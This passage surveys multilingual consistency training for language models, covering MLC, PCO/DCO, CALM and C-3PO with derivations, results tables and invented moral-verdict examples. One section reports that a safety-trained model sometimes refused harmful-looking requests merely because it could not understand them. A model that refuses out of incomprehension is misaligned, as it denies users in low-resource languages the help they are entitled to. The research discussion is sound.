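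Zheng and colleagues justify freezing each side in turn by reporting that average performance fell by half a point without it. Without freezing, the slope also includes a term that is larger for the less certain language, so English and Hindi would meet at about 0.63. Freezing removes this small advantage for the more confident language, which is a little surprising given the argument for giving confidence more weight.

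The large version of xTune's base model averaged 70.0 on seven datasets after ordinary training on English examples, and 74.9 with xTune. Only part of such gains comes from training the model to agree across languages. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a smaller model scored 74.9% after training on labelled English examples and 78.8% when Zheng and colleagues added labelled translations. Penalizing differences between the model's predictions for each example and its translation raised the score to 79.7%. Agarwal, Meghwani and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Multilingual Consistency in Enterprise Applications*, put equivalent questions in several languages into each training batch of a modern language model and report accuracy gains of up to 23.9% in languages other than English.

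In xTune, the divergence is always an addition to an ordinary loss on labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S$$

(The full method also has a second stage, which uses a frozen copy of the first-stage model as a further target.) Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to give the same answer to differently worded versions of each yes-or-no question about chest X-rays. When they used the symmetric divergence alone, without the labels, the model learned to say "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

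Adding a loss on the correct answers solved this. Rewording flipped the answer on 4.4% of questions, down from 14.6%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, but the sample had 158 questions, so that difference could be chance. The rewordings were all in one language, but the same collapse could happen with translated moral questions. When those have no answer key, a developer would have to rely on labels for easier questions or on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

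Agreement on the training prompts may also fail to carry over to new ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested an output-agreement loss on differently worded prompts, again in one language. On Llama models, the loss gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of the methods compared on a validation set, but not on unseen wordings and tasks. The paper's hypothesis is that every kind of training already shapes the output distribution, so a loss on the model's internal states may have a more distinctive effect.

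### Aligning internal representations

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a loss for safety training in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. A model represents a prompt internally as vectors, or long lists of numbers. For each harmful request, the software takes the vector at the last token of the prompt in every language, normally from the model's final layer. It passes each vector through a linear map trained along with the model and scales the result to length one. The resulting vectors for one request in $m$ languages form the columns of a matrix.

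The loss pushes these columns toward *collinearity*, meaning that they all lie on one line through the origin. A matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how far it extends along each of its main directions, and if the columns are collinear, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The Multi-Lingual Consistency loss, or MLC, rewards a large $\sigma_1$ compared with the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLC}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

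averaged over the requests. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences between singular values. With two languages and a temperature of 0.2, which Bu and colleagues recommend, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.07 when the angle is 60 degrees, and below 0.001 when they coincide. Most of the pressure has gone well before the vectors match.

The gentler approach seems to help. Bu and colleagues also tried penalizing the angle between every pair of vectors directly, which raised the average safety rate from 95.9% to 98.1% but lowered the score on a multilingual exam from 52.7% to 45.9%.

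The method needs little data. Bu and colleagues used 2,835 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer in English, and had GPT-4o translate only the requests into nine other languages. They trained the model with DPO on the English answers and added the MLC loss on the translated requests. The table gives average results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns of figures are safety rates on held-out requests in the ten training languages. The last two are Qwen's rates of unsafe answers on MultiJail, in five of those languages and in five others.

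| Training | Qwen, safe (%) | Gemma, safe (%) | Qwen on MultiJail, training languages, unsafe (%) | Qwen on MultiJail, other languages, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 81.8 | 17.3 | 8.1 |
| DPO in English | 66.4 | 81.5 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| MPO | 65.5 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| DPO in English with MLC | 95.9 | 96.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Adding MLC to DPO raised Qwen's safety rate in Swahili from 7.2% to 92.8%. Agreement between pairs of languages on whether the answer was safe rose from 54% to 97%. MPO, the anchor method of Zhao and colleagues, did worse here than in its original tests. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that training every method on their data may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

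The MLC term treats all languages alike, but the labelled answers are in English, and Bu and colleagues attribute the gains to a strong anchor. When they combined MLC with weaker safety training than DPO, the other languages improved less. The experiment shows that a shared representation can spread a judgment learned in one language to others, but it doesn't test whether languages without labels can correct each other.

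### What matching representations guarantee

A language model computes the first token of its answer from its final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, the same vector that MLC normally aligns. If that vector were identical for the English and Swahili versions of a prompt, both answers would start with the same token. This may be why the trained model often answered in English when the prompt was in a low-resource language. One test prompt asked in Swahili which country should be bombed, if one had to be. The untrained model named Kenya, while the trained model replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it.

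A reply like that is safe and matches a refusal in English, but the model hasn't made the same judgment in both languages. Bu and colleagues note that the model sometimes blocked harmful requests because it was unsure what they meant. Qwen's score on the multilingual exam also fell from 55.2% to 52.7% after training, though Gemma's rose. Aligning a middle layer instead of the last one preserved more of this ability but gave smaller safety gains.

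Even perfect collinearity wouldn't guarantee matching verdicts. The loss constrains only the part of one vector that the linear map keeps, so the rest of that vector can differ. The model's later tokens also depend on its representations of the whole prompt and of the answer so far. The loss is also as low for vectors pointing in opposite directions as for identical ones, although the vectors for translations usually start out pointing roughly the same way. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, conclude from experiments on factual knowledge that shared representations may contribute to consistency but aren't sufficient for it.

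Refusals may also be unusually easy to spread across languages this way. When Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text, the average safety rate stayed at 96.6%. A request for help with a crime is usually still recognizable after losing a clause, whereas removing a clause from a moral dilemma can change the verdict.

### A round trip through the other language

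Liu and colleagues compare answers directly, using a round trip through translation. Given a Hindi prompt, they imagine translating it into English, sampling an English answer from the model, and translating the answer back into Hindi. This gives a distribution over Hindi answers:

$$q_{\text{hi}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{x',\,y'}\tau(y\mid y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x')\,\tau(x'\mid x)$$

Here $x'$ is an English version of the prompt, $y'$ is an English answer, and $\tau$ is the probability that the translator produces a given translation. The model is consistent if its direct Hindi answers have the same distribution as its round-trip answers through English, and likewise for its English answers and a round trip through Hindi.

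Their definition lets them sharpen or flatten the round-trip distribution before comparing the two distributions, by raising its probabilities to some power and rescaling them to add up to one. They allow this because a round trip involves three random steps, so it tends to spread its answers more widely than direct sampling. With only two verdicts, however, some power will turn any distribution into any other that favours the same verdict, so a verdict with probability 0.51 in English and 0.99 in Hindi would count as perfectly consistent.

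To train for consistency, Liu and colleagues proposed *penalized consistency optimization* (PCO). For a Hindi prompt, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{hi}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\beta_{\text{hi}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{hi}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and for an English prompt it minimizes the corresponding loss, with its own strength $\beta_{\text{en}}$. The first term penalizes moving away from the reference model, which prevents the collapse that Sadanandan and Behzadan saw. The second rewards answers that are likely under the round trip. The strength $\beta$ multiplies the reward here, whereas in the objective of Rafailov and colleagues it multiplies the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ now means more change. The round trip uses the frozen reference model, so neither language's target moves during training.

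The best possible distribution follows in two steps. Writing the divergence as an average under $\pi$ puts everything inside one expectation, which is itself a divergence plus a constant:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{hi}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta_{\text{hi}}\log q_{\text{hi}}\big]=\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,q_{\text{hi}}^{\,\beta_{\text{hi}}}}{Z}\Big)-\log Z$$

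The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and doesn't depend on $\pi$. A divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;q_{\text{hi}}(y\mid x)^{\beta_{\text{hi}}}$$

Liu and colleagues describe this as a weighted geometric mean of the model's direct answers and its round-trip answers.

If translation is perfect in the invented example, the round trip from Hindi returns the English probabilities. With both strengths at 1, the new Hindi probability of "wrong" is proportional to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the probability of "not wrong" is proportional to 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. After rescaling, "wrong" gets 0.69. The English calculation multiplies the same numbers, so the English probability of "wrong" falls from 0.9 to the same value.

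An ordinary geometric mean would give 0.6, the same value the symmetric divergence led to. PCO's result is sharper because its two exponents add up to 2 instead of 1, which in effect adds the two languages' log-odds as if they were independent pieces of evidence. A language at 0.5 has log-odds of zero and adds nothing, so English would stay at 0.9 and the other language would move to match it, which fits the idea that a confident answer should move an unsure one.

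Adding log-odds also changes answers that already match. If two languages each assign "wrong" a probability of 0.6, both probabilities would rise to 0.69. Liu and colleagues extend the objective to any number of languages by multiplying in a round trip through each. With all strengths at 1, twelve languages that each started at 0.6 would end at 0.99. Adding log-odds makes sense for independent evidence, but a model's languages share weights and much of their training text, so the same evidence may be counted many times.

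### Balancing the two strengths

The strengths don't have to be equal, but their product has to be 1 for the guarantee of consistency to hold. If $z$ is the log-odds of "wrong" before training, and an asterisk marks the optimum, then

$$z_{\text{en}}^{*}=z_{\text{en}}+\beta_{\text{en}}z_{\text{hi}},\qquad z_{\text{hi}}^{*}=z_{\text{hi}}+\beta_{\text{hi}}z_{\text{en}}$$

When $\beta_{\text{en}}\beta_{\text{hi}}=1$, multiplying the Hindi equation by $\beta_{\text{en}}$ gives the right-hand side of the English one, so $z_{\text{en}}^{*}=\beta_{\text{en}}z_{\text{hi}}^{*}$. The log-odds have the same sign, so both languages favour the same verdict. With more than two candidate answers, both languages rank them in the same order.

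| English strength | Hindi strength | English after training | Hindi after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.89 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The last two rows violate the condition. With both strengths at 0.5, the answers in the two languages move closer but still differ. With both at 2, each answer moves so far toward the other that the languages swap verdicts.

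Strengths of 0.1 and 10 nearly turn English into an anchor, a setting Liu and colleagues tested with Swahili and Yoruba. English barely moves, but Hindi overshoots it, and the chance of getting "not wrong" in Hindi drops to about one in a billion. This result is perfectly consistent by their definition, because both languages rank the answers the same way and differ only in sharpness. A user who asked ten times in English would probably get "not wrong" at least once, while a user asking in Hindi would almost certainly see no sign of doubt.

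### Replacing sampling with regression

Optimizing PCO directly is expensive because the expectation is over answers from the model in training, which has to generate new ones at every step. *Direct consistency optimization* (DCO) avoids this, much as DPO does, by using the known optimum. Everything in the formula for $\pi^*$ comes from the frozen reference model, so the software can calculate targets for a fixed set of answers and train the model to match them:

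$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{hi}}=\sum_{y}\Big|\,s_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta_{\text{hi}}\log q_{\text{hi}}(y\mid x)\Big|$$

The score $s_\theta$ is the model's raw value for an answer, before the step that turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score would not change the probabilities, so the software never needs to calculate $Z$, which would require a sum over every possible answer. In early trials, squaring the differences worked less well than taking their absolute values.

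For the Hindi prompt with both strengths at 1, the target for "wrong" is log 0.2 + log 0.9, or −1.71, and the target for "not wrong" is log 0.8 + log 0.1, or −2.53. Turning these scores into probabilities gives 0.69 for "wrong", the PCO optimum. The method uses no majority vote or answer key, but it needs parallel prompts and parallel candidate answers. For a moral question, the candidate answers could simply be "wrong" and "not wrong" in each language.

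### When translation loses something

The guarantee of consistency relies on the assumption that translation is invertible, meaning that every prompt and answer has exactly one counterpart in the other language and translating it back recovers the original. This assumption also means DCO needs little compute, because a round trip then requires only the probability of the translated answer given the translated prompt. The assumption nearly holds for option letters and the names of capital cities.

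Moral vocabulary can be hard to match across languages. In Hindi, *galat* can mean morally wrong or incorrect, *anuchit* is closer to improper, and *paap* means sin. A translator might use any of them for "wrong", depending on the context, and translating *anuchit* back into English could give "improper" or "unfair". Legal terms have similar problems when two legal systems divide up offences differently.

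Imperfect translation can break the guarantee. Suppose each round trip reverses the verdict 20% of the time. The English probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.74 in Hindi, and the Hindi probability of 0.2 becomes 0.32 in English. With both strengths at 1, the optimum is 0.81 in English and 0.42 in Hindi, so even perfect training would leave the two languages with different verdicts.

A developer can restore invertibility by allowing only two labels in each language and treating each label as equivalent to its counterpart in the other languages. The paired labels may still cover different cases. If the Hindi label suggests a graver offence than "wrong" does, a model could reasonably apply it less often, and training would treat a difference in meaning as an inconsistency. It would help to check the labels with native speakers, as Farid and colleagues did with their translation systems.

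### What DCO achieved on questions with answer keys

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 26 languages across three benchmarks. MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XCSQA of common-sense questions, and BMLAMA of factual statements to complete, such as "Berlin is the capital of". In the main experiments, they paired English with one other language at a time and set both strengths to 1. They measured consistency with RankC. The table gives the range of average changes, in percentage points, for the largest model from each of five model series.

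| Benchmark | Consistency with English | Accuracy in other languages | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | +4.8 to +12.6 | +0.5 to +8.5 | −0.9 to +1.6 |
| XCSQA | +4.6 to +9.1 | +1.3 to +4.7 | −2.5 to +1.1 |
| BMLAMA | +12.3 to +16.7 | +12.2 to +17.6 | +1.4 to +8.1 |

Across all nine models, consistency fell in only two of the 378 combinations of model, benchmark and language. Qi and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote this work, retested the method on three models and found gains in every combination of model and benchmark.

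The BMLAMA results are the best evidence that knowledge can transfer between languages in both directions. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on English and Spanish, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 57.4% in Spanish and from 62.7% to 69.0% in English, the stronger language. When they paired Korean with French, with no English in the training data, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 52.5% in Korean and from 36.7% to 53.7% in French. Under one-way training, the language serving as the anchor could have improved only as a side effect.

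DCO also did nearly as well as DPO trained on labelled correct answers. In joint training on twelve languages of MMMLU, DCO raised Qwen2.5-14B's consistency by 10.6 points, compared with 12.3 for DPO. On Aya-Expanse-8B, DCO gained 5.3 points and DPO 1.3. Running DCO after DPO gave the highest consistency on four of the five models in this comparison.

These experiments score fixed candidate answers, whereas a model giving moral advice usually reasons first. Liu and colleagues ran a small test in English and Chinese that optimized PCO directly while the model wrote out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. The overlap between the problems it solved in each language rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. That measure ignores mistakes that the languages share, and it doesn't compare the reasoning.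 *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same answer in several languages through different supporting claims. Farid and colleagues saw this in the trainer case.

### Transfer to other subjects

A developer with no answer key for moral questions might train a model to answer exam questions consistently across languages and hope that the consistency carries over to moral questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 questions from one MMMLU subject, high school microeconomics, and tested it on five other subjects. Average consistency with English rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics, high school mathematics and college mathematics. Accuracy in languages other than English also rose, by 12.4 points in college mathematics.

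World history gained much less. Consistency rose by about 3 points on average and fell slightly in Swahili, while average accuracy outside English didn't improve. History started with higher consistency than most of the other subjects, but only slightly higher than medical genetics, which gained 10 points. History questions often require interpreting a passage, which is closer to answering a legal or moral question than doing a calculation is.

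All these subjects also use the same answer format, a choice between four letters. Qi and colleagues trained models on one benchmark and tested them on another, and found that consistency transferred weakly unless the two had similar answer formats. Training on multiple-choice exams is therefore unlikely to make a model's written moral advice agree across languages. Moral questions with fixed verdicts would be closer in subject, but their answer format would still differ from that of written advice.

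### Whether confidence is a sign of being right

DCO raised accuracy without using any correct answers. Liu and colleagues explain this through entropy, which is low when a model is confident. They argue that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it usually spreads its probability widely and is less often confident in a wrong answer. Multiplying the distributions from different languages then lets the languages in which the model has that knowledge outweigh the others.

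They checked this on MMMLU with Qwen2.5-14B. The average entropy was 0.41 nats on questions the model answered correctly and 0.98 on those it got wrong, where an even spread over four options would be 1.39. Entropy varied a lot within both groups, so confidence was an imperfect guide to individual questions. It was still useful, since the theoretical optimum reached 77.0% accuracy, higher than the untrained model achieved in any single language, including English (72.5%).

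The same reasoning probably holds for some legal and moral questions. If a statute sets a notice period of 30 days, a model that has learned the rule in one language will probably be confident in that language and vague in others. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so if a model hesitates about it in a low-resource language, the hesitation more likely reflects poor comprehension than a different moral view.

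On a contested question, low entropy may only mean that the training text was one-sided. Suppose a model is trained on a long debate about euthanasia in one language and answers "wrong" in that language with probability 0.55. In another language, its training text mostly gives one religious tradition's position, and it answers "wrong" with probability 0.95. DCO with equal strengths would move both probabilities to 0.96. The model would lose its uncertainty in the language with the richer evidence, because the method treats a well-informed 0.55 the same as a guess.

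This also makes mutual agreement less neutral than it looks. In the invented example, the entropy of the verdict is 0.33 nats in English, 0.50 in Hindi and 0.67 in Spanish. With all strengths at 1, the three languages would settle on a probability of 0.77 for "wrong", which is closer to English than a simple average of their probabilities would be. If a model is usually most confident in the language it has read most, equal strengths will often favour English even if no one chose it as the anchor. Before training, a developer could test for this by comparing the entropy of moral verdicts across languages and checking whether the more confident verdicts match human judgments more often, using questions on which people in different countries agree.

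## Pulling every language toward a consensus answer

A consensus method combines a model's answers in all languages into one target, then trains every language toward it. It needs no answer key, and by design no language's norms serve as the standard for the others. Writing about questions of fact in *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) prefer it to an English target because, like training languages toward each other, it can use knowledge that the model has only in other languages. On moral questions, the appeal is closer to fairness, because English counts as much as Hindi.

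The combined answers also exist before training starts, so a developer can read them and check, for instance, how often they match the usual answer in one country.

### Three ways to combine the answers

In the invented example, the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.9 in English, 0.6 in Spanish and 0.2 in Hindi. If each language counts as one vote for its more likely verdict, "wrong" wins by two to one. The average of the three probabilities is 0.57. The geometric mean is 0.60, which comes from multiplying each verdict's probabilities across the languages, taking the cube root and rescaling the results to add up to one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the log-odds. DCO, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds the log-odds instead, which is why it reached 0.77 with all strengths at 1.

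A vote discards both the size of the majority and the confidence of each voter. In all four rows of this table, "wrong" wins by two to one:

| English | Spanish | Hindi | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In the third row, two languages that are barely above even outvote one that is nearly certain, but the average and the geometric mean both favour the opposite verdict. In the second row, near-certainty in Hindi reverses the geometric mean's verdict but not the average's. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls averaging democratic and the geometric mean pessimistic, because one very low probability can pull the geometric mean down.

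Each mean is the distribution closest to all the languages, but they measure closeness with the KL divergence in opposite orders:

$$q_{\text{avg}}=\arg\min_q\sum_\ell\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell\,\|\,q),\qquad q_{\text{geo}}=\arg\min_q\sum_\ell\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\ell)$$

The first result follows from writing out the divergences. The only part that depends on $q$ is $-\sum_y\big(\sum_\ell p_\ell(y)\big)\log q(y)$, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to the sum of the languages' probabilities.

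Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that, whichever answer is right, both means give it a log-probability at least as high as the average of the individual log-probabilities. If "not wrong" is right in the invented example, the three languages' log-probabilities average −1.15, while the ordinary average scores −0.84 and the geometric mean −0.92. DCO's sharper distribution, which gives "wrong" a probability of 0.77, scores −1.48, worse than the languages do on average. A vote that the developer treats as certain gives the losing verdict zero probability, so it scores negative infinity if that verdict is right. The guarantee for the two means holds for each verdict separately, so it also applies to questions that divide people, if the score weights each verdict by the share of people who hold it.

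A developer could train toward the ordinary average by holding it fixed and using the one-way KL loss, with 0.57 in place of the English probability. All three languages would then settle at 0.57. The main published methods instead push probabilities past this average. Elhady and colleagues reward each mathematics answer with the logarithm of its share of the samples from all languages. This reward favours certainty, as does their reward based on English. CALM and C-3PO, the two methods that use votes, train with DPO to prefer the winning answer.

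### A vote over sampled answers

CALM was designed for questions whose answers don't depend on culture. Wang and colleagues tested it on MEDQA, a set of medical exam questions, and X-CSQA, the commonsense benchmark that Liu and colleagues also used. The method has four steps:

1. The model receives a multiple-choice question in English, Chinese and French. In each language it writes three explanations, each followed by an answer.
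2. The option with the most votes among the nine answers wins.
3. The software pairs each response that chose the winning option with each response that chose another one. It translates the winning response into the language of the losing one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the winning response as the chosen answer.

With only nine samples, chance partly decides which answer wins on a close question. In the invented example, if the model gave three answers each in English, Spanish and Hindi, "not wrong" would win about 31% of the time. CALM would then train the model's English answers away from the verdict it gives nine times in ten in English.

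Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Self-RAG, a model that looks up documents before answering. They report average accuracy gains of 3.8 points on the medical questions and 5.6 on the commonsense ones. On the commonsense questions, Llama gained more in Chinese (from 52.1% to 57.6%) than in English (from 73.1% to 74.1%). Fine-tuning on only the winning responses raised the Chinese score to just 53.2%, so the contrast between winning and rejected responses seems to matter. Consistency rose from 57.7% to 61.1% in Llama and from 50.5% to 57.3% in Mistral. Liu and colleagues got smaller consistency gains from CALM on another benchmark, and accuracy sometimes fell.

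The winning answer was slightly more accurate than the answers in any single language. If nine voters were each right 60% of the time on a two-way question, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 73% of the time. The small advantage suggests that the model makes many of the same mistakes in different languages, or that its answers in weaker languages cancel much of the benefit of voting.

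CALM did about as well as training on correct answers only. When Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs whose chosen answer matched the answer key, Llama scored 62.5% on the English medical questions, compared with 63.5% with CALM. On the commonsense questions, Mistral scored higher with this filtering than with CALM in English (73.2% against 68.1%) but lower in Chinese (51.8% against 56.8%). Filtering also left fewer pairs to train on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

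Wang and colleagues suggest that a winning answer may come with better reasoning even when it is wrong. One question described a farmer who could raise a good chicken but wasn't ready to "move up" to something else. The right answer was a cow. The winning response answered "rooster", but it explained that "move up" means taking on something harder, which the losing response, "hen", had missed. This is only one example, but DPO on whole responses does train the reasoning along with the verdict. If most of the winning responses on moral questions came from one language, the model would learn to use that language's arguments in the other languages too.

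In these experiments, English supplied 47% to 58% of the winning responses, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 33% under an equal split between the three languages. The final training pairs are in the language of the losing response, and about one-fifth of them were in English. Most of the training therefore corrected Chinese and French responses, often with a translated English one.

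Wang and colleagues also found that training on more languages helped. When they trained Llama on commonsense questions in English alone, it scored 60.8% in French and 42.5% in Japanese. Adding French and then Chinese raised these scores to 65.0% and 44.0%, although the model never trained on Japanese. But the untrained model scored 49.2% in Japanese in their main experiment, so the English training may have lowered the Japanese score by more than French and Chinese raised it. They warn that training on one language after another can make a model worse in the others.

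### Trusting the steadier language

In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) have Llama-3.1-8B answer each question about a country's culture several times in English and several times in the local language. They use an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that software can compare their meanings, to measure how similar the answers within each language are to each other. Instead of counting votes, they make the language with the more similar answers the teacher for that question.

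The software picks the teacher language's most typical answer and translates it into the other language. The model then gets ordinary supervised training on a short dialogue in that language, in which it gives its old answer, criticizes it and replaces it with the translated one. Soegeng and colleagues adapted this training from an earlier method and left out its DPO stage, which they describe as ineffective.

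Soegeng and colleagues tested the model on BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge from 16 countries and regions. Its average score on questions in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, with gains in every region. The average in the local languages barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%. Scores rose from 62.9% to 72.3% for questions about Spain in Spanish, but fell from 60.1% to 55.7% for questions about China in Chinese and from 4.2% to 1.7% for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The researchers blame a shortage of training data for the losses in low-resource languages.

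Choosing the teacher language at random raised the English average to only 55.9%, so steadiness gave some indication of which language had the correct answer. If one-sided training text made the model's answers to a moral question steady in one language, this method would transfer that language's view in full, whereas a vote among several languages could outnumber it.

### A vote where no answer is correct

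The experiment closest to a contested moral question is Cross-lingual Cultural Consistent Preference Optimisation (C-3PO), by Resck and colleagues. They also started from BLEnD, which asks, for instance, what the most popular sport in Mexico is, and offers options that each come from a different country. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to remove the country from each question and translate the options. Without the country, "What is the most popular sport?" has no correct answer, because football fits Mexico and baseball fits the United States.

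The dataset has 393 such questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. Most questions appear with several sets of four options, which makes 1,980 items per language. Resck and colleagues kept 79 questions for testing. They checked a sample of 240 items and found that 1.7% still mentioned a place and 7.1% had minor translation faults.

The method builds its training data by taking the model's most likely answer to each item in every language. The answer given in the most languages becomes the consensus, even without a majority, so three languages out of eight can be enough. If answers tie for first place, the method drops the item. For every other item, it creates one preference pair per language, with the consensus as the chosen answer.

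Suppose that a model answers "football" in five languages and "baseball" in two, and that its Greek output is unreadable. The rejected answer is "baseball" for the two "baseball" languages, the unreadable output for Greek, and one of the other options, picked at random, for each of the five languages that already agree. The pairs for those five languages discourage the model from drifting away from the consensus, but they also make it more certain of an answer it already gives.

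Some languages disagree with the consensus more often than others, so most corrections could end up in a few languages. The method discards some items to balance the corrections across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of corrections then ranged from 222 in Spanish to 273 in Persian. The balance was much rougher in Qwen-2.5-3B, with 278 in Spanish and 502 in Greek. Each training batch contains all eight versions of one item, so the model learns the same answer in every language at once.

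### Agreement when some answers are unreadable

Resck and colleagues use a *singleton* form of Fleiss's kappa, $\kappa_S$, which puts each output with no recognizable answer in its own category, so that it never counts as agreeing with another output. If these outputs all shared one category, a model could score well by failing to give a recognizable answer in any language.

Suppose a model answers ten questions in three languages. It says "wrong" in all three on three questions and "not wrong" in all three on two, and its outputs on the other five are unreadable. With one shared category for unreadable outputs, agreement is perfect and kappa is 1. With singletons, the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.5, and the agreement expected by chance is

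$$P_e=\Big(\tfrac{9}{30}\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac{6}{30}\Big)^2+15\Big(\tfrac{1}{30}\Big)^2\approx 0.147$$

which gives a $\kappa_S$ of 0.41.

The extra categories raise chance agreement by $\varepsilon/(Nn)$, where $N$ is the number of questions, $n$ is the number of languages, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of unreadable outputs. The increase is 0.017 in the small example, but it would be only 0.00003 for C-3PO's 391 test items and eight languages if 10% of outputs were unreadable. Resck and colleagues prove that the effect on kappa approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

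### What C-3PO changed

C-3PO raised $\kappa_S$ by 0.07 to 0.10 on multiple-choice questions. The table also shows the share of items that got the same answer in all eight languages, and $\kappa_S$ when the models answered in their own words.

| Model | Multiple choice, $\kappa_S$ | All eight agree (%) | Free answers, $\kappa_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 9.2 → 14.6 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
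| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 18.2 → 25.1 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 35.5 → 47.8 | 0.24 → 0.28 |

Even after training, the best of these models gave at least two different answers on more than half of the items.

Putting worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's pairwise agreement from 56.1% to 62.6%, slightly above C-3PO's 61.5%. But Resck and colleagues found that the examples made models repeat the same answer regardless of the question, which kappa penalizes. C-3PO scored higher on kappa than the examples did for every model.

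To test free answers, the researchers asked the 79 test questions without options and matched the short replies to a list of 2,364 concepts. C-3PO improved consistency in 29 of 30 comparisons across models, language groups and prompts, and 12 of these gains were statistically significant. The relative gains were about as large as with multiple choice, but agreement started much lower. This was partly because two answers with the same meaning count as different if the list doesn't cover their wording. These results are more encouraging for moral advice than the finding by Qi and colleagues that consistency transfers weakly between benchmarks with different formats. But the free questions covered the same kinds of topics as the training questions and asked for only a short phrase, whereas moral advice usually includes reasons.

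### Harder and softer votes

Resck and colleagues tested several other ways of choosing the consensus. A strict majority requires at least five of the eight languages to agree. A soft vote adds up the probability that each language gives to each option and picks the option with the highest total. They then added three refinements to the soft vote, one at a time:

- *Confidence weighting* multiplies each language's probabilities by $w_\ell=1-H(p_\ell)/\log 4$, where $H$ is the entropy, so an undecided language counts for little.
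- *Hard negatives* use the model's second choice in that language as the rejected answer when its first choice already matches the consensus.
- A *margin gate* drops items on which the top two options are less than 0.15 apart in the combined distribution.

In the invented example, the soft vote gives 0.57 for "wrong" and 0.43 for "not wrong". A margin gate would drop the question because the difference is only 0.13. Confidence weighting, with log 2 in place of log 4 because there are two verdicts, gives English 63% of the total weight, Hindi 33% and Spanish 3%. This raises the combined probability of "wrong" to 0.66, and the question stays in. Weighting by confidence can therefore make a disputed question look settled, mostly because of one language.

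The next table gives the change in multiple-choice $\kappa_S$ compared with the simple vote. Each row from the third on adds a refinement to the row above.

| Rule | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.081 |
| Soft vote | +0.002 | −0.006 | −0.039 |
| With confidence weighting | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.022 |
| With hard negatives | +0.002 | −0.006 | −0.009 |
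| With margin gate | −0.001 | +0.012 | −0.022 |

Only the first two changes for Gemma are statistically significant, and both are losses. Under strict majority, 14% to 33% of the training items had no consensus, compared with 5% to 10% under the simple vote. Resck and colleagues tuned the training settings for the simple vote, so the other rules might do better with their own settings.

Even the soft rules use probabilities only to pick a winning answer, and DPO then trains toward that answer the same way whether it led by 0.16 or 0.9.

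### What Llama lost

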